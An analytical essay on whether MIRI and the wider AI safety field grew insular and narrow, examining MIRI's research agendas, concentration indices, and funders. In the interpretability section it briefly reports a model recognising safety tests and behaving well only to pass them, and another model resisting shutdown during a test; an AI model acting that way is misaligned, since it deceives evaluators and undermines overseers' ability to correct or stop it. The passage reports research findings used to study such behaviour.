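In 2020 some of MIRI's staff moved into rural groups where they lived and worked together. The pandemic is a much simpler explanation for the move than a frightened organization withdrawing from the world, even though MIRI's leaders also lost confidence in existing alignment research that year. Many people formed small households with friends or colleagues in 2020 so that they could see someone without catching COVID-19, and a group that could work anywhere had little reason to stay in an expensive city under lockdown. The move would be evidence of insularity only if MIRI had planned it before the pandemic or kept the arrangement long after the danger had passed.

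Former staff of CFAR, MIRI's close partner in recruitment, disagree about how isolated people there were. In the LessWrong discussion of Jessica Taylor's 2021 post, an anonymous writer claimed that people who stayed at CFAR came to feel that friends and family outside could not understand the world's problems, and spent most of their time with one another. Someone who had worked at CFAR from 2015 to 2018, and also at MIRI, replied that this did not match their experience at all and that their friendships outside the community had grown stronger in those years. A second former employee, who worked there from 2016 to 2020, called several of the anonymous writer's claims flatly false.

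The first of these former employees did recall a feeling at CFAR that it was the only organization really trying to work things out, and remembered arguing against it. They also objected to treating CFAR and MIRI as one place, since the two had very different cultures. People in the same small office can evidently have quite different social lives, so a few people's memories can't establish how isolated the staff were on average.

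### Was MIRI insular before it was alarmed?

If threat made MIRI insular, it should have become more insular after 2017, when its leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner. Its record as the Singularity Institute, its earlier name, suggests that its ties to outside experts were already weak long before then.

In a blog post, the charity evaluator GiveWell (2010) wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject, but it judged that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. In a conversation with GiveWell about which outsiders had endorsed its work, recorded by Open Philanthropy (2011), the institute named two rich supporters, the investor Peter Thiel and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and mentioned that Google had hired a friend of the community to work on human-level AI. Tallinn had reportedly spent several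 days searching the Bay Area for someone with a good rebuttal of the institute's ideas, found nobody, and become a donor. He did try to find critics, but a few days of conversations in one region are a poor substitute for years of expert review, and the institute had apparently not arranged anything better.

Holden Karnofsky, one of GiveWell's two executive directors, then published a detailed critique on LessWrong, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). Its opening note quotes Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, who had read a draft. Muehlhauser generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or mistaken but not yet answered "in clear argumentative writing". So twelve years after its founding, the institute had still not answered some basic objections in a form that an interested outsider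 could assess. Karnofsky counted Muehlhauser's frankness in the institute's favour.

The community engaged openly with the critique. According to Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky*, it became the most-upvoted article ever on LessWrong, and the institute's staff posted two replies. Karnofsky later ran Open Philanthropy, which became one of MIRI's largest donors. MIRI could evidently listen to a critic who had read its work closely, but it was worse at reaching experts who hadn't.

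MIRI was already distant from mainstream experts at least six years before its leaders shortened their forecasts, and it broadened its recruitment in 2018. Both facts count against threat-rigidity. MIRI's general fear of AI was even older, but it was there throughout, so it can't explain a change. The best evidence of narrowing after 2017 is the loss of feedback on unpublished work, which MIRI expected to result from secrecy.

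### Trust, vetting and ridicule

Hiring strangers takes a lot of effort for a small organization. Alex Altair, who recently chose applicants for a new research team called Dovetail, told Transformer that when a random person applies, "I'm like, 'Well, now I have to vet you.'" With someone he already knew, it was "just so much easier". A large company can fund a recruitment department and absorb a few bad hires, but in a team of five, one bad hire is a fifth of the staff. Research may also take years to show results, so the mistake can go unnoticed for a long time. An applicant's known concern about AI risk is therefore a convenient sign that they will keep working on the problem without supervision.

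The same habit keeps out people who would disagree. Ngo attributes it partly to urgency, which fits the threat explanation, but also to the field's newness, the abstractness of the risk and the influence of its founders. He suggests that as more people come to worry about AI, it will matter less whether someone worries already and more whether they are competent. The vetting explanation similarly implies that friends should matter less once strangers can offer reliable evidence of their ability, such as a good record in a training programme. Applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years, so this evidence is now much easier to find, although it usually comes from a mentor in the same circle.

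Academic ridicule is a good explanation for why the field built its own forums. GiveWell noticed people laughing off the subject in 2010, and Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion of alignment researchers to how one feels about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". A researcher viewed that way can't expect a fair review, let alone a university post. Ridicule explains less about recent years, since Saphra told Transformer that safety is now very popular among computer science students, and the reasons Krueger heard in 2023 did not include hostile reviewers. People seem to have kept avoiding academic venues out of habit and convenience after the ridicule faded.

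Some of the distance from the public was deliberate. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the field long avoided public attention because it might set off a race to build superintelligence. There was some basis for this worry, as Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller on the danger helped to motivate the founding of OpenAI. Anton Leicht, a commentator quoted in the article, still doubts that a popular movement would help, because more popular concerns could displace extinction risk. Avoiding publicity to prevent a race is a communication strategy, much like withholding a dangerous result, and it gave researchers no reason to avoid criticism from experts who already knew about the risk.

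## Agenda narrowing: how concentrated the research became

A research group that has only ever studied one problem is specialized, but its agenda hasn't narrowed, because narrowing is a change over time. Threat-rigidity predicts such a change, so a group that did the same mathematics before and after a scare gives the theory little support.

### Measuring concentration

One simple index of concentration is the sum of the squares of each programme's share of the total effort. A group with a single programme scores 1, and a group with four equal programmes scores 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If the second group moved to shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, it would score 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal programmes that would be just as concentrated. For this group, that number would fall from 4 to about 1.9, even though it could still list four programmes on its website.

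A field can become narrower even as every organization in it becomes more varied. If ten organizations of the same size each pursue a different approach, each has a concentration score of 1, but the field's score is only 0.1. If they all then divide their work equally among the same four approaches, each organization's score falls to 0.25 while the field's rises to 0.25.

The index also depends on how finely people divide the research into programmes. Counting one programme as two lowers the score even if the research stays the same.

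### MIRI's search for new foundations

In August 2016, MIRI (2016) announced that about half of its research effort would go to a new agenda called Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems, led by Jessica Taylor. The rest would stay with agent foundations, which gives a concentration score of about 0.5. Taylor's agenda was based on the assumption that powerful AI would work much like existing machine-learning systems, and MIRI hoped it would encourage machine-learning researchers to work on alignment.

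The even split did not last. MIRI's leaders came to expect human-level AI somewhat sooner, though according to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), staff still saw a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built it by 2035. They also concluded that if it did come soon, it would more likely resemble existing machine learning.

That conclusion favoured Taylor's agenda, yet MIRI cut the agenda back the same year. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) says this was because the agenda's problems, though highly important, had proved less obviously tractable than MIRI's other research. The researchers working on it also moved on to other projects, on good terms, and Taylor left in June 2017. In a group this small, a few departures can end a programme whether or not anybody feels threatened.

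Instead, MIRI put much of its effort into finding an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way of training AI systems. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a system's internal numbers in whatever direction reduces its errors. Nobody designs the result by hand, so it is hard to tell what the trained system is aiming at. MIRI wanted a different foundation for optimization, designed from the start to be transparent and easy to align. It could be slower or less convenient than existing methods, but it had to work on a similarly wide range of problems. The programme's two other themes were finding parts of thinking that could be very transparent and running software experiments on deeper alignment problems than researchers had previously tested that way.

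MIRI believed that a powerful system built on principles like today's would be too opaque to align, however much researchers improved its reliability. It therefore tried to replace the basis of machine learning, even though it thought time was short. If it was right about opacity, a short deadline did not make work on existing systems any more useful.

Agent foundations continued alongside the new programme. Garrabrant and Abram Demski wrote "Embedded Agency", which presented its open problems as parts of one difficulty: nobody knows how to describe good reasoning by an agent that is itself part of the world it reasons about. But Garrabrant's grades for its public progress in 2018 were lower than MIRI's grades for the three years before, on the same scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable):

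| Research area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| How an agent can model a world that contains it | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| How to delegate safely to another agent | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The grades fell partly because MIRI was publishing less. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) notes that the private share of its research was larger than Garrabrant had expected. Researchers had probably also shifted their effort between areas, since one reason Soares gave for predicting fewer new public results for 2017 was the number of researcher hours going into each area.

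In its 2018 review, MIRI called progress on the new programme steady and significant but much slower than it would like, partly because of the usual difficulties of writing software. By late 2019 the research team was about to reach 20 people, and annual spending had grown to around $6 million. MIRI (2019) quoted Soares as feeling less confused each week, but disappointed at how much time had gone into sorting out his own concepts. He expected exciting results "reasonably soon".

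A year later he had largely given up. In December 2020, MIRI (2020) published his verdict that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Soares was unsure which of three causes was to blame:

- MIRI had carried out the work badly.
- The problem was inherently too difficult.
- The underlying theory was flawed.

A better-run attempt at MIRI's research could succeed if poor execution caused the failure, but would waste several more years if the theory was wrong. Soares still had some hope in the theory, and some staff stayed to try to rescue the work. Outsiders could not help find the cause because MIRI had kept most of the research private.

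Speed was also part of the decision. Soares thought alignment researchers had a deadline, so a project that moved too slowly was worth abandoning even if it might eventually succeed.

The failure did not make MIRI's leaders any more hopeful about other people's ideas. They remained quite pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals they had seen, and said that MIRI's next directions were unlikely to resemble those popular elsewhere. They were considering three options, which could be combined:

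- MIRI could become a home for a more diverse portfolio of projects, since its leaders were now less certain about the best line of attack.
- It could explore for a while and then commit to an entirely new approach.
- It could carry ideas from the failed programme into future plans in a different form.

In the end MIRI shifted much of its work to policy and public communication.

### A familiar response or a new one?

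The ideas behind the 2017 programme came from Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, who were all already at MIRI. Fallenstein had begun a predecessor of the work around 2015. Soares called the programme "quite contiguous" with agent foundations and told readers that if logical induction didn't excite them, the new work probably wouldn't either. The agenda that MIRI cut was its newest and the closest to what machine-learning researchers elsewhere were doing. One reading is that MIRI's leaders responded to a closer deadline by going back to their own ideas.

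In other respects the programme differed from earlier work, since it relied on software and engineers. The plan to pursue several programmes at once also dated from 2015, before the leaders shortened their forecasts. MIRI (2017) told donors that it was now acting on that plan, that it could afford to grow, and that most of its experiments would probably fail. By contrast, organizations under threat usually cut spending and avoid experiments.

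MIRI's agenda may not have narrowed. MIRI later described the engineering-heavy research as its primary focus from 2017 to 2020, but did not publish how it divided its effort. If the new programme took 60% of the effort, agent foundations 30% and everything else 10%, the index would be 0.46, slightly less concentrated than the even split of 2016. With shares of 80%, 15% and 5%, it would be 0.67. Both sets of shares are guesses, and both calculations count the new programme as one line of research although it had several themes.

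Individual researchers also worked on quite different problems. In 2019 Edward Kmett was trying to design programming languages that were both efficient and highly reliable. Evan Hubinger was studying how to stop a trained system from developing goals of its own, and Demski had moved from classical decision theory toward theories of learning. MIRI described its management as "pretty flat" and said that researchers, especially the mathematicians, followed their own view of the problem. In 2020 Garrabrant published Cartesian frames, a framework for describing agents. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when all of one's hypotheses may be false. Hubinger compared 11 leading proposals for building safe AI, so at least one person at MIRI was studying outside approaches closely.

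The way the programme ended is stronger evidence against threat-rigidity than the way it began. A group withdrawing under threat should become more attached to its existing plan, but after less than four years MIRI's leaders publicly abandoned their favourite project without a replacement ready. Lack of money did not force them to, since Open Philanthropy alone had given MIRI $4.38 million that year. MIRI thought that living and working together in rural areas during the pandemic had helped, because researchers tested their disagreements sooner and changed direction more often. Staff had been considering a move away from the San Francisco Bay Area for several years, so the pandemic was not the only reason they liked the arrangement.

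The leaders' unchanged opinion of outside research fits threat-rigidity better. The failure of MIRI's own programme didn't make rival approaches any more promising in themselves. It did give MIRI's leaders a reason to be less confident in dismissing them, because they had relied on the same judgment to choose their own programme. However, they were already sceptical of mainstream approaches before 2017, so the threat may not have caused their scepticism.

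### When one big bet makes sense

Concentration can be the best use of limited resources even when nobody feels threatened. Suppose an organization can fully fund one research project with a 10% chance of success, or divide the money among three independent projects. If each smaller project has a 5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, so splitting is better. If each has only a 2% chance, that figure falls to 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%, and the single project is better. The two plans are equally good when each smaller project has about a 3.5% chance, so splitting is better only if a project with a third of the money keeps slightly more than a third of the chance it would have with full funding.

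Large teams help some kinds of research more than others. A mathematician can work on a theorem alone, and a second may not help much, but MIRI said its new software work benefited much more from a large team. Dividing 20 researchers among three such programmes would have left an average of fewer than seven for each, when the software work was already moving too slowly.

The bets also have to be independent. Suppose all three rest on a shared assumption with a 10% chance of being true, and each has a 50% chance of success if it is. Each bet still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is only 0.1 × (1 − 0.5³), or 8.75%, which is worse than the single bet. At MIRI, several projects that all assumed the need for new theoretical foundations might have added less diversity than the same number of independent projects.

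A narrow organization can make its field broader by doing work that nobody else will do. *2018 AI safety literature review and charity* described MIRI as focusing on mathematics that academics were unlikely to produce. If MIRI had divided its staff among the most popular approaches, it would have scored as less concentrated, but the field would have lost much of its work on one approach and gained a little on several others.

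### Counting approaches across the field

The most detailed recent count is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which covers work from the end of November 2024 to the end of November 2025. It sorts the field into about 70 research agendas, from training models to admit bad behaviour to mathematical theories of agency. The 74 entries that list outputs contain 772 papers and posts between them, counting a paper again if it appears under more than one entry. They fall into seven broad groups:

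| Group | Outputs listed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping and controlling models' behaviour | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability and other work on models' internals | 202 | 26% |
| Tests of what models can and will do | 183 | 24% |
| Theory, including agent foundations | 65 | 8% |
| Alignment involving several AI systems, people or institutions | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to supervise or explain AI | 25 | 3% |
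| Systems designed to be safe by construction | 13 | 2% |

Across the 74 entries, the concentration index is about 0.024, the value that about 42 agendas of equal size would give. Across the seven groups, it is about 0.22, the value for four or five approaches of equal size. The same papers can therefore be used to argue that the field is narrow or that it is remarkably varied. Both figures describe the field at a single point in time, so they can't show whether it has narrowed.

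Comparisons with earlier years don't settle that either. The review's *Methodology* page reports about 800 links in 2025, up from about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023, but says this is because the reviewers "looked harder and the field has grown". They also reorganized the categories. New sections in 2025 covered model character, training data and the alignment of several AI systems, which suggests that the field was adding approaches, though a new section may just rename older work.

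The number of papers on a topic is a poor guide to how many people work on it. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time people work on iterative alignment, which means improving a model's behaviour by repeatedly adjusting its outputs, and 10 to 50 on unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model. The review lists 18 outputs for each. Arb Research estimates that two to 20 people work on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. The field is probably far more concentrated by staff than by papers, because the largest group works at companies that publish only some of their work.

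The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* spent only about two hours on each entry and used only public information. It acknowledges that it mostly captured work on problems that are already clear enough to write papers about. A review like this would have missed nearly all of MIRI's 2017 programme, its largest. The review also contains some errors. A reader from AE Studio pointed out that the company's entry gave made-up titles for its papers, apparently produced by a language model. Such errors could noticeably change the smallest counts but would hardly affect the broad groups.

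A smaller share of a growing field doesn't necessarily mean fewer researchers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts about 600 technical staff at 67 active organizations, about twice as many staff as in 2022. An approach whose share of staff halved over that period would therefore still have about as many people. Agent foundations' share of papers fell by much more than half between 2020 and 2025, according to *Whose Safety?*, and the 2025 review lists only ten outputs for it. But the review lists nearby theoretical work separately, including ten outputs on how different minds might arrive at the same concepts and six on the mathematical theory of learning agents.

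The estimate of 600 people evidently leaves out most of those doing iterative alignment. An even split of 600 people across 74 entries would put about eight on each. Many approaches may therefore have too few people, which is the opposite of the usual complaint.

### Leaving a popular bet: mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is a good test of whether AI safety can move away from a popular research direction. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, said that the subject had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Its most ambitious aim was to reverse-engineer a model completely, so that people could see how it reached each decision and check whether it was deceiving them.

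Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher, had long been sceptical of interpretability and left it out of a 2021 list of important problems for this reason. He and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that large models are complex systems like the weather, which nobody forecasts by tracking individual molecules. They added that an explanation short enough for a person to understand would have to leave out most of a model that fills terabytes, including the unusual cases that are often the dangerous ones.

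They also listed methods that had disappointed people. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a model's decision, barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence responded to quite different sentences in another dataset. DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how the model Chinchilla did a single task, and their explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

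Hendrycks and Hiscott wanted the field to scale down its investment and judge the approach by its record, not by the "sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". They recommended studying patterns across many neurons instead, a method Hendrycks had helped develop, so he was not neutral. Their description of the returns as "roughly nonexistent" is also too strong, since interpretability had produced some useful tools.

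DeepMind's interpretability team reached a milder version of the same conclusion through its own experiments. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features". Researchers hoped each feature would match a concept people could recognize, and they measured progress by how accurately a given number of features reproduced the original activity. But the team admitted in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) that it didn't know what a better score meant, because perfect accuracy was unrealistic and nobody knew how much error was acceptable.

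The team learned more by testing the method on practical tasks. The researchers had predicted that a classifier built from these features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The features did help researchers discover things they weren't looking for, such as a goal that someone had deliberately hidden in a model. In March 2025 the team lowered the method's priority because it didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's investment.

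In late 2025 the team went further and gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team would now choose work that addressed specific safety problems and could be tested on existing models. His example came from Anthropic, whose Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in the company's usual tests. The model was recognizing the tests and behaving well to pass them. When researchers suppressed this awareness by subtracting a pattern from the model's internal activity, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simpler method.

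The team now aims to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is promising, and to start with the methods that take the least effort. For example, when Google's Gemini model resisted shutdown during a test, the researchers simply read its written reasoning. Gemini seemed confused about whether finishing its task or allowing the shutdown mattered more. After they clarified the instructions, it always allowed the shutdown.

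A prominent team therefore left a popular approach, published its reasons and criticized its own earlier choices. This is hard to reconcile with threat-rigidity, since the team also thought that human-level AI might arrive fairly soon. The earlier rush into interpretability doesn't fit the theory well either. It was a fashion that hundreds of people took up within five years, and few of them could have been falling back on a well-learned response. Admiration for a few leading researchers can concentrate a field without any threat. Hendrycks praised Nanda for changing direction openly, but blamed the field's "genius worship" for letting the approach dominate for so long.

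The test is incomplete because it concerns only one team, and that team did not ask everyone to follow. Nanda and colleagues wrote that ambitious reverse-engineering might still work and that some researchers should continue it. The 2025 review can't show how many others followed, because the period it covers ended just as the team announced its change. It lists 44 outputs on sparse autoencoders and related methods, 33 on reverse-engineering and only three on pragmatic interpretability.

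Some critics thought the new approach was too narrow. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that when researchers judge interpretability against simpler methods, work survives if it scores well, even if it produces little understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years. The commenter worried about the "sense of scarcity and tension" this would create, and felt that much of the field had given up on solving alignment. Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that these could substantially reduce the risk.

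The commenter's worry resembles threat-rigidity, but it concerns researchers' ambitions more than their methods. People who expect powerful AI soon may all choose projects that produce results quickly, and dozens of different agendas could then depend on the same assumption that future systems will resemble present ones. DeepMind's team openly assumes this for the case where powerful AI arrives soon. The assumption may well be right, but if it is wrong, many of the field's projects will fail together.

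## Funding and the youth of the field as explanations

Even when nobody feels threatened, researchers can come to share an assumption because the same few donors fund them, and a young science can look closed and eccentric. Both explanations are simpler than threat-rigidity, and each could account for part of what critics complain about.

### How a few donors can narrow a field

Suppose 100 people apply for grants each year, 25 for each of four approaches. The main donor thinks one approach is better, so it accepts 40% of the applications for that approach and 20% of the rest. In the first year the favoured approach gets 10 grants, or 40% of the total, and each of the others gets five. If applicants notice this and each year's applications divide in the same proportions as the previous year's grants, the favoured approach gets 57% of the grants in the second year and 73% in the third. The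 concentration index rises from 0.25 for the original applications to 0.55 for the third year's grants, even though the donor has not changed its opinion, ruled out any approach or told anyone what to work on.

Real donors have a reason to rely on their own opinions. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, point out that people trying to prevent an extinction can't learn from earlier ones, and can't easily tell afterwards which grant helped. They have to use indirect signs of success, and their choice of signs depends on how they already expect the danger to arise. A donor who thinks dangerous AI will come from language models will count a good paper on language models as progress. If grantmakers and researchers read the same forums, they will probably choose the same signs.

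However, some grant criteria favour variety. Effective altruists often ask what would have happened without a grant. Campos and Schiff explain that a researcher who takes up a question ten teams are already working on may add very little, because one of those teams might have found the same result anyway. A donor who applied this reasoning consistently would look for neglected approaches.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, built something similar into its procedure. SFF (2020) described its system as generally favouring grants that at least one evaluator is excited about, even if the others aren't. If six evaluators each gave a conventional project 6 out of 10, while an odd project got 10 from one of them and 2 from each of the others, the odd project would average only 3.3. It would lose under a system based on averages, but SFF's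 system might fund it. The disadvantage is that one over-optimistic evaluator can also get a harmful project funded, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

Applicants' guesses about what funders want are harder to document because organizations rarely admit to them. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, recalls strategy meetings in which people asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" He compares the situation to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer. His test is whether another funder could become a group's majority funder if the main one left, and he thinks the answer is often no. He acknowledges that he would benefit if donors spread their money around, because he advises donors and runs his own grantmaking fund. He doesn't say which organizations held those meetings or whether any of them dropped a plan as a result.

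### How concentrated the money is

Campos and Schiff call Open Philanthropy the field's main grantmaker and put its grants at $330 million by 2023. The organization, now called Coefficient Giving, has grown quickly since. In its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grantmaking reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects over $1 billion in 2026. These totals are much higher than Transformer's figure of $205 million since January 2024, perhaps because Coefficient Giving doesn't publish every grant.

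Most of this money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, through their foundation Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, and a little over $200 million of that came from other donors.

The 2025 figures in the table for Coefficient Giving and SFF come from the funders themselves. SFF's figure is the $34.92 million that SFF (2025) expected to distribute in that year's round. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates what the other funders give.

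| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 351 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| SFF | 35 | 30 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Smaller funders together | under 30 | under 65 |

Coefficient Giving's share is about 70% in 2025 and 56% in 2026. The concentration index falls from a little over 0.5, the value for two equal funders, to about 0.37. Much of that fall comes from including the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, whose programme also covers biosecurity and cybersecurity. Without it, the 2026 index would be about 0.48. The figure for Longview, which mainly advises wealthy donors, is double the amount it seems to have moved in the first half of the year. The table also counts some money twice because funders give to one another.

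The amount available from other funders may matter more than the shares. An organization that Coefficient Giving turned down in 2025 could seek some of the roughly $150 million available from other funders. In 2026 it could seek some of more than $500 million, even excluding the OpenAI Foundation. This should make applicants less anxious to please the largest funder, provided the other funders judge proposals differently.

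Coefficient Giving is also making larger bets. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organization led by Geoffrey Irving, which is nearly as much as all its AI safety commitments for 2024. Its grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

The order of events is a problem for the funding explanation. Campos and Schiff trace the complaint that AI safety is a "near-monoculture" partly to rationalist culture, which formed in the late 2000s and early 2010s. Open Philanthropy's AI programme began later, in about 2016, and its early influence probably made the field more varied, because it supported people who were less pessimistic than MIRI and preferred experiments on existing systems. Concentrated funding may have sustained a closed circle, or replaced one dominant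 outlook with another, but it did not create the original circle.

### A funder that paid for disagreement

Open Philanthropy made its first large decision about MIRI in 2016. It considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000 instead, despite "strong reservations" about the research.

MIRI had submitted five of its best recent results, all from agent foundations. Open Philanthropy had its technical advisers review them and also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, who ran its AI programme, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, although one praised a paper that few computer scientists could have written. The advisers compared the total output to what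 an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They agreed strongly that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind today's systems.

Open Philanthropy funded MIRI anyway, partly because it thought somebody should work from MIRI's beliefs that catastrophe was unusually likely and standard safety measures unusually weak. It also doubted its own verdict, since so few people were qualified to give one. In 2017 it granted MIRI another $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. An outstanding machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction, though Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of MIRI's research on balance.

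Open Philanthropy, the field's largest donor, supported an approach that most of its advisers rated poorly and said it did so for the sake of variety, which is close to the opposite of narrowing. MIRI didn't adapt to its donor either. Open Philanthropy had thought it might rate MIRI's newer machine-learning agenda more highly than agent foundations, but MIRI cut that agenda in 2017 and began looking for a replacement for gradient descent, a project even further from the mainstream.

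Across the field, funders' opinions may have had more effect. The main donor's advisers had rated agent foundations poorly, and it later shrank to a tiny share of AI safety papers, as the funding explanation would predict. But the success of language models gave researchers a good reason to study them regardless of donors' views, so the decline is only weak evidence for that explanation.

In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended $7,703,750 for MIRI, more than 15 times the 2016 grant, but published a much shorter explanation of only a few sentences. Open Philanthropy wrote that a committee had set the amount by combining its members' judgments, and that its own view of the basic pros and cons had changed little. It mentioned no new review of MIRI's research, most of which was private by then. The committee may have known more than it published, but outsiders lost a detailed assessment of MIRI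 around the time they lost access to most of its results.

MIRI judged that it could keep its research secret without losing its funding, and its donors proved it right. A university laboratory that stopped publishing would soon lose its grants, whereas MIRI's support grew. Smaller donors kept giving too. According to MIRI (2018), the fundraiser it launched within days of announcing the nondisclosure policy raised $946,981 from 345 people, passing its first target of $500,000 but missing its second of $1.2 million. The policy may have put off some donors, but the fall in cryptocurrency prices that year may also have reduced donations, since many MIRI supporters hold cryptocurrency.

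### Did MIRI follow the money?

If funding determined MIRI's direction, its income should change before its work does, and the new work should suit its funders.

| Year | MIRI's finances | What MIRI did |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy gives $500,000 after considering $3 million | Divides its research between two agendas |
| 2017 | $3.75 million over three years from Open Philanthropy | Cuts the machine-learning agenda and starts a private programme |
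| 2020 | About $6.4 million in support | Gives up on the private programme as its main focus |
| 2021 | About $20 million in two cryptocurrency gifts | Continues scaling back its alignment research |
| 2024 | $16 million in reserves | Expands its communication and governance teams |
| 2025 | Raises $3.4 million of a $6 million target | Plans further growth, by an uncertain amount |
| 2026 | $12.9 million in two more gifts | Plans to hire with more confidence |

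MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) lists that year's support as $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from SFF and about $1.1 million from others, so Open Philanthropy supplied nearly 70%. Its $4.38 million was half of the new two-year grant plus half of the roughly $1.06 million remaining from an older one. MIRI expected this to cover around 60% of its budget and felt it was in "an unexpectedly good position to grow". Eight months later, it announced that its main research programme had largely failed.

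The clearest case of behaviour not following funding is that MIRI cut its spending despite receiving two large gifts in 2021. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) reported that an anonymous investor gave tokens that MIRI sold for $15,592,829, and that Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave $4,378,159. MIRI's annual spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022. The anonymous donor allowed it to spend only $2.5 million of the gift each year until 2025, but that limit didn't force it to cut spending by 30%. It cut spending because it had lost confidence in the research, which more money couldn't restore.

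Large reserves also meant that MIRI had less need to explain itself. It ran no fundraiser between 2019 and 2025. A charity that must persuade hundreds of people every winter has to describe what it achieved, and some of those people will ask awkward questions. When MIRI resumed fundraising in 2025, readers asked several such questions. One reader wanted a list of its outputs and budgets for recent years, and thought withholding most of its work was a poor strategy for raising money from the public.

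A MIRI employee replied to this reader in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* that MIRI wanted to stay free to try strange projects, each with a small chance of success, without exhaustively justifying them. The employee added that donors who wanted to buy a known product should give MIRI less, and described budgeting as deciding whether something was worth doing and then finding the money. This account fits MIRI's record, although any charity would prefer to describe itself as independent of its donors.

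MIRI (2024) said it did not know how many of its old funders would support the communication and policy work it had begun the year before. An organization that chose its strategy to please donors would presumably have found out first. MIRI thought the new message might be easier to fund because it was simpler and extinction risk had become a popular subject, so hope of new money may have made the decision easier, but there is no sign that a shortage of money forced it.

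Money had more influence on MIRI's size. Its $6 million fundraising target for 2025 would give it $16 million on hand, enough for two years at its expected annual budget of $8 million. Before the result was known, *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* left open whether the communications team would hire one or two people or many more, partly because of funding. MIRI had also waited until it could support a larger team before acting on its 2015 plan for several research programmes. In both cases MIRI had already decided what it wanted to do, and its income affected how much it could attempt.

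The fundraiser brought in $1.8 million from about 350 donors and $1.6 million in matching money from SFF. Just over half the donors were new, but they provided only 38% of the donations. In June 2026 MIRI announced two more gifts, $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, which together were about five times the shortfall. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) says that its reserves had roughly tripled.

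Moskovitz had indirectly paid for MIRI's mathematics too. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020) lists $6,243,750 as its part of the 2020 grant. His fortune therefore supported MIRI's private research and, six years later, its public campaign. MIRI changed its strategy first, and the money for the campaign came three years later. Loyal donors let an organization abandon a failing plan without going bankrupt, but their support may rest more on trust in the people than on checks of the work.

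The people who judge grants sometimes come from the organizations that receive them. SFF (2025) named MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, and its president, Nate Soares, among the twelve evaluators in that year's round, and awarded MIRI the matching grant the same year. Their role doesn't show that either had a say over MIRI's grant, and in a small field the best-informed judges usually work for possible recipients. But this arrangement gives an insular field fewer outside opinions than its number of funders would suggest.

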